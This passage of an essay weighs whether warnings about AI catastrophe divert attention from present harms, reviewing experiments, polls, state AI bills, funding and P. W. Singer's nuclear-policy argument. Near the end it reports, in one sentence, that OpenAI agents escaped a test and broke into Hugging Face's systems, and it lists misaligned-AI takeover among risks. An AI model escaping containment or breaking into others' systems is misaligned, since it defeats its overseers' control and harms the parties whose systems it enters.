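Unlike a spending programme, a ban on automated nuclear launch needs almost no money, so a legislature could pass it and still pay for retraining. The ban would use up some committee time and political goodwill. Whether it would also use up public attention is a separate dispute.

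*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) separates the urgency of a risk from the size of its consequences. Urgency depends on whether harm is already occurring, how fast it spreads and how long people have left to intervene. The report recommends long-term monitoring for widespread harms that build up gradually and leave plenty of time to respond. That is sensible if the harm stays reversible, but it could be a serious mistake if workers lose their bargaining power before the monitoring shows a clear problem.

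The United States is replacing its nuclear command network. This is a reason to act soon, even if a nuclear war is very unlikely in the next few years, because designers can leave out a dangerous connection more easily than a later government can remove it.

### Measures that help with both

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years, on most questions about AI. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* sets out what the two sides agree on. Both think current AI should not have autonomous control over nuclear weapons, government decisions or other critical systems. They also want AI companies to disclose their safety measures, submit to independent audits and protect whistleblowers, and they want governments to employ more people who understand the technology.

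Most of these measures would help against both kinds of harm. An audit that finds a model giving confident wrong answers is useful to voters and intelligence officers. A government with its own experts can question a contractor's claims about missile-warning software and a company's claims about its chatbot's safety for teenagers. Hospitals and warning centres could have staff handle some cases without AI, so they keep the skills needed to notice its mistakes.

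In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say they should have made clearer that resilience also helps with diffuse risks. A trusted free press, for example, could expose a forged video during an election or an international crisis. Vermeer similarly says that AI safety research can reduce harms that are less severe than extinction but more certain. Cutting the number of nuclear weapons would not help unemployed graduates, but it would limit the damage from a nuclear war whether or not AI helped cause it.

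Slowing the race to build more powerful AI might reduce the most dangers at once. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five, including a war to stop a rival from getting ahead, a takeover by misaligned AI and the gradual loss of human control. The arguments for these dangers rest on different assumptions, so doubting one is not a good reason to dismiss the rest. But a slower race would also delay AI's benefits, and each country would need some confidence that its rivals were slowing down too.

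Other measures reduce one danger and increase another. Limiting the best hacking models to a few trusted companies gives defenders time to fix their software, but it also gives those companies more power. Letting the restriction expire after several months would reduce this conflict and lose little security, because openly available models have recently been only months behind the leading ones.

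## Does talk of catastrophe draw attention from present harms?

A ban on automated nuclear launch would cost almost nothing, but some critics think that merely talking about AI catastrophes does damage. Their distraction argument has three premises:

1. The public, journalists, donors and legislators have limited attention.
2. Talk of an AI catastrophe takes up attention that would otherwise go to harms AI is already causing.
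3. As a result, people do less about those harms.

The first premise is hardly in doubt, since a committee can't spend the same hour on two different bills. The other two are causal claims, so testing them requires some idea of what would have happened without the talk of catastrophe. All three could be true even if the danger of a catastrophe is real.

### Who has made the argument

The best-known early version of this argument is a June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted by Price, that called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive. According to Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, the editors mainly worried that doomsday talk could make countries race harder to build AI, raising the danger of war, and that it could let a small group of technology executives dominate the debate about rules. Alex Hanna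 and Emily Bender made a similar case in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (Scientific American, 2023), where their examples of real harm included wrongful arrests and deepfake pornography.

Meredith Whittaker of Signal has argued for years that talk of catastrophe draws attention from present harms. In 2023 she called the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warnings a distraction from more pressing threats, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*. Her main reason, quoted in Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, is that waiting for a threat that also endangers the most privileged people implies that harm to everyone else does not matter until then. This is partly a moral objection, and it would still apply if attention were unlimited. In November 2025, according to El Louadi,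 Whittaker said that science-fiction scenarios were diverting public conversation while three or four companies gained unprecedented power.

The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here*, from October 2026, says that scenarios such as the hacking of nuclear weapons help people avoid thinking about AI that does exactly what it is told. Its main example is Lavender, an AI tool that the Israeli army used to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza, according to the journalist Yuval Abraham. So the present harms in this argument include military ones.

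AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the social effects of automated systems, takes a milder position. It accepts that long-term risks are serious but objects to the outsized attention superintelligence receives.

Price replies that people can care about both kinds of risk, and that good regulation has to deal with both because decisions made now may limit later choices. He considers the quarrel between the two camps itself an unnecessary distraction.

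### What alarming headlines do to other worries

The most direct test of the second premise is Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total, most of them American and 1,500 of them British. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick favourable results afterwards.

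Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about present harms and a third about benefits, while the control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

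The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and slightly in the third, though the increase in the third could be due to chance. If the headlines had distracted people from present harms, these ratings should have fallen.

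In the second study, however, people who had read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the large number of hypotheses. In the third study, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of only some, the rating was a statistically insignificant 0.11 points higher. The second study's result was therefore probably a fluke, though a small effect is still possible.

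The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people stop worrying about bias or lost jobs. They are weaker evidence about priorities, because participants could give every danger a high score, while a legislator with time for one bill has to choose. Participants also rated the impact of catastrophic outcomes about the same as that of present harms, which suggests that the scale may be too coarse to detect a change in priorities. They also read five headlines only once, which is very different from following the news for three years.

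Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, consider the wider question still contested. They point out that the experiments do not settle what happens to funding, regulation and the choice of experts. They also cite Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

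A rival view is that one worry about AI makes people more open to others. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* (2025) predicts this in most cases. The 0.18-point rise in the first study fits that view, but the third study gives it little support.

### Which harms people fear most

In all three of Hoes and Gilardi's studies, people were more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe. Their main worries included ethical problems, bias, misinformation and job losses. In the third study, participants also thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe over the next ten years.

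People may have become more worried about catastrophe since 2024. The Nation quotes the data scientist David Shor's finding that 64% of American voters think it "very or somewhat likely that AI could pose a threat to humanity's survival". But "somewhat likely" and "could" make the statement easy to agree with, and somebody who put the chance of extinction at 5% might well do so. The statement also does not compare extinction with job loss, so the same person might be more afraid of losing a job.

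*Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* (Schonander and MacCarthy, 2026) reports that a Pew Research Center survey from spring 2025 found Americans more concerned about AI than people in 24 other countries. Almost half of Americans had little or no trust in their government to regulate AI effectively. These results measure overall concern and trust, so they do not show which harms people had in mind.

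Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* and concluded that jobs, relationships and mental health worry people more than extinction does. They also argue that warnings about extinction have failed to mobilise people for long. If so, such warnings probably take little attention away from anything else, and campaigners against catastrophe would do better to talk about present harms. Most of these researchers work for advocacy groups, which have an interest in finding messages that work but no obvious interest in this particular result.

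None of these surveys measures how much people fear that AI will cause a nuclear war. Shor's statement does not specify how AI might threaten humanity's survival, Pew's comparison is about AI in general, Hoes and Gilardi report catastrophic outcomes as a group, and Trippenbach and colleagues contrast everyday harms with extinction in general. We therefore cannot tell whether people who fear an AI catastrophe are thinking of missiles, engineered diseases or a scenario from a film. Pollsters would learn more by asking whether the government should deal first with an AI-caused nuclear war, job losses, false information or harm to children.

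### From talk to neglect

Swoboda and colleagues examine four effects through which talk of catastrophe is said to cause neglect of present harms: more hype and investment, policy debates dominated by executives who favour self-regulation, companies steering discussion towards the future, and politicians writing laws for future AI. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of catastrophe caused it, and whether it would distract from present harms.

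Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think the success of ChatGPT explains this better than fear does. Executives are prominent in the AI debate, but executives in industries such as tobacco and energy also had influence, and they usually played down the risks. Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence that companies consistently steer discussion towards the future. Google, for example, took an image generator offline in 2024 because it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. That same year, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed laws against deepfakes and vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks.

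They conclude that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported", though they accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, someone worried about present harms might want developers to remove bias from training data, while someone worried about extinction might consider this useless. One author, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, but readers can check the reasoning themselves.

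A bigger problem is that some of the evidence is out of date. In 2025 Newsom signed a law on catastrophic risks after all. In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, which does not fit the portrayal of executives as wanting to regulate themselves. Critics have adapted their argument. The 2023 editorial warned that doomsday talk weakened the case for regulation. By 2026 David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, was accusing Anthropic of using fear to get regulation that suited it. Both claims could be true at different times, but the first implies too little regulation and the second too much of the wrong kind.

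### What legislatures have done

If talk of catastrophe crowded out present harms, we would expect legislators to spend much of their time on catastrophes. In *The State of State AI*, Gluck, Do and Rice (2025) sorted 210 American state bills from 2025 that affected industry. The table shows the share of bills in some of their categories, and a bill could fall into more than one.

| Subject | Share |
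|---|---|
| Automated decisions with serious effects on people | 11.7% |
| Generative AI, such as labels on AI-made content | 10.9% |
| Employment | 9.6% |
| Health | 8.8% |
| AI safety, including testing and protection of whistleblowers | 5.4% |
| Chatbots | 3.8% |
| Frontier and foundation models | 2.9% |

The two categories closest to catastrophe, AI safety and frontier models (the most advanced ones), together make up 8.3% of the bills. Some of those bills probably also address smaller harms. Even California's law on frontier models counts serious injury to more than 50 people, or $1 billion in damage, as a "catastrophic risk", according to The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI*. Researchers use far higher thresholds.

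The laws that passed show a similar pattern. None of the 11 bills that Gluck and colleagues list as signed by October 2025 was about frontier models, while several dealt with chatbots or health care. California and New York later enacted laws on frontier models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* lists only one federal AI law for 2023 to 2025, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which targets intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes.

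States had enacted 109 more AI laws by 1 July 2026, according to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026). Fourteen of these regulated companion chatbots or similar products, and at least six restricted health insurers' use of AI. At that point, only Illinois was close to passing another frontier AI law. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* also found that chatbots were the largest category of AI legislation by a wide margin.

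These numbers show that catastrophe has not taken over state lawmaking, but legislators might still have passed more laws on present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction. California and New York, the two states that enacted frontier AI laws in 2025, also enacted companion chatbot laws that year. This is the opposite of what we would expect if concern about catastrophe crowded out work on present harms. However, both are large states with well-staffed legislatures, and smaller states may have to choose between the two more often.

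In Congress, too, some of the same people work on both problems. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) describes two bills by Republican senator Josh Hawley, both co-sponsored by Democrat Richard Blumenthal. One would require developers to submit frontier models for government evaluation before release, and the other would ban AI companions for minors. Reason, a libertarian magazine that dislikes both bills, thought the companion ban was more likely to pass.

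Critics can point to one important loss. Brennen reports that broad protection against algorithmic discrimination, one of the harms they mention most, almost completely collapsed in 2026. Colorado heavily cut back the law it had passed two years earlier. But federal pressure on the states is a likelier cause than talk of catastrophe. In December 2025 Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws that were more than minimally burdensome, and named child safety among the subjects that federal rules should leave to the states. Brennen thinks this may have pushed legislators towards child safety, which would mean that one present harm drew attention from another.

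Schonander and MacCarthy show how Congress could make a similar choice. They propose one law on catastrophic risks and another on harm to consumers, and would leave jobs and energy use for later because a narrow package could win support from both parties. Their proposal is evidence for the first premise, but it also suggests that the division may not be between present and future harms, because it would address harm to consumers before harm to workers.

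Alarm about catastrophe can produce laws quickly. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. According to AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*, OpenAI dropped its opposition to four California bills the same day, and Newsom signed two of them the next day. Truthout's *AI Techno-Utopianism and Doomsday Threats Distract From Big Tech's Current Harms* concludes that the panic led to little legislation. That seems too strong for California but closer to the truth for Congress, which has passed no comparable law. To find out whether the alarm drew attention from present harms, somebody would have to check whether bills on jobs, bias or chatbots stalled in the same weeks.

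### News coverage and money

Talk of catastrophe is more likely to crowd out present harms in news coverage, because a front page or a news programme has little room. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* criticises journalists for rarely asking, in their many articles about Coxon's resignation, whether people who build AI are the best judges of its dangers. It quotes Bender's complaint about whom the media treat as experts. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments do not address this complaint, because readers may worry about present harms as much as before and still seldom hear from the people who study those harms.

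However, Prospect's article is an opinion piece, not a count of coverage. Coxon's resignation also gave critics an occasion to write about other harms, as The Nation's article shows. A fair test would count stories about bias, work and mental health before and after 8 September and compare them with the usual trend. Swoboda and colleagues cite a similar check from 2023, which found that Google searches for AI ethics and related harms had held steady or grown as concern about extinction increased.

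The evidence on money is the weakest. El Louadi says that catastrophic narratives divert funding but gives no figures for how much work on present harms has lost. Swoboda and colleagues report that AI ethics organisations continued to receive funding, again based on the 2023 analysis. Neither establishes what donors would have done without the talk of catastrophe. Research on hiring bias probably loses nothing when a foundation that exists to prevent nuclear war pays for a study of AI in early warning, but it may lose the full amount if a government agency pays for that study from a fixed budget for research on AI and society.

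### Singer's version of the argument

Writing in AI Frontiers, P. W. Singer makes a similar argument about nuclear policy. He thinks researchers and officials are so fixated on machines launching nuclear weapons that they neglect more likely ways for AI to contribute to a nuclear war. He would rather they worked on slowing arms races, strengthening defences, teaching leaders what AI can and cannot do, and limiting hypersonic weapons.

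Singer counts scores of research projects on AI's willingness to start nuclear wars, backed by millions of dollars. The funders he lists include the American defence and energy departments, Anthropic, the MacArthur Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation. He adds that the wider study of existential risks from AI has received several billion dollars. But he doesn't break down these sums or say how much his own priorities receive, so his numbers cannot show that the more likely dangers get too little funding.

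The boundary between the two kinds of research is also less clear than Singer suggests. RAND's workshops in 2017 dealt largely with whether AI could find hidden missiles and submarines. Most of the eight uses of AI discussed at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting in 2026 did not involve automatic launch. A grant for "AI and nuclear risk" may therefore pay for the research he wants. His criticism applies better to simulations in which a language model plays a head of state, though officers can learn something about the models' advice even from those.

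Singer also calls measures to keep AI away from nuclear weapons "purely symbolic". Biden and Xi found it easy to agree on human control, he argues, because neither would have considered giving it up. But an agreement reached so easily probably took little effort away from pursuing a treaty on hypersonic weapons, which would be far harder to negotiate. It could still do harm if governments cited it as proof that they had dealt with AI and nuclear weapons, and then put off the harder talks. Singer gives no example of this.

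His claim should be easier to test than the original distraction argument because both sides of his comparison concern the same outcome, so nobody has to weigh deaths against lost jobs. Researchers could sort nuclear grants and official meetings by the danger they address and ask specialists how much each kind of work lowers the chance of war. If Oliver Guest's rough estimates are anywhere near right, Singer has good reason to want more work on the other dangers, but machines taking over launch decisions still account for almost a third of the nuclear risk that AI adds, which is too much to ignore.
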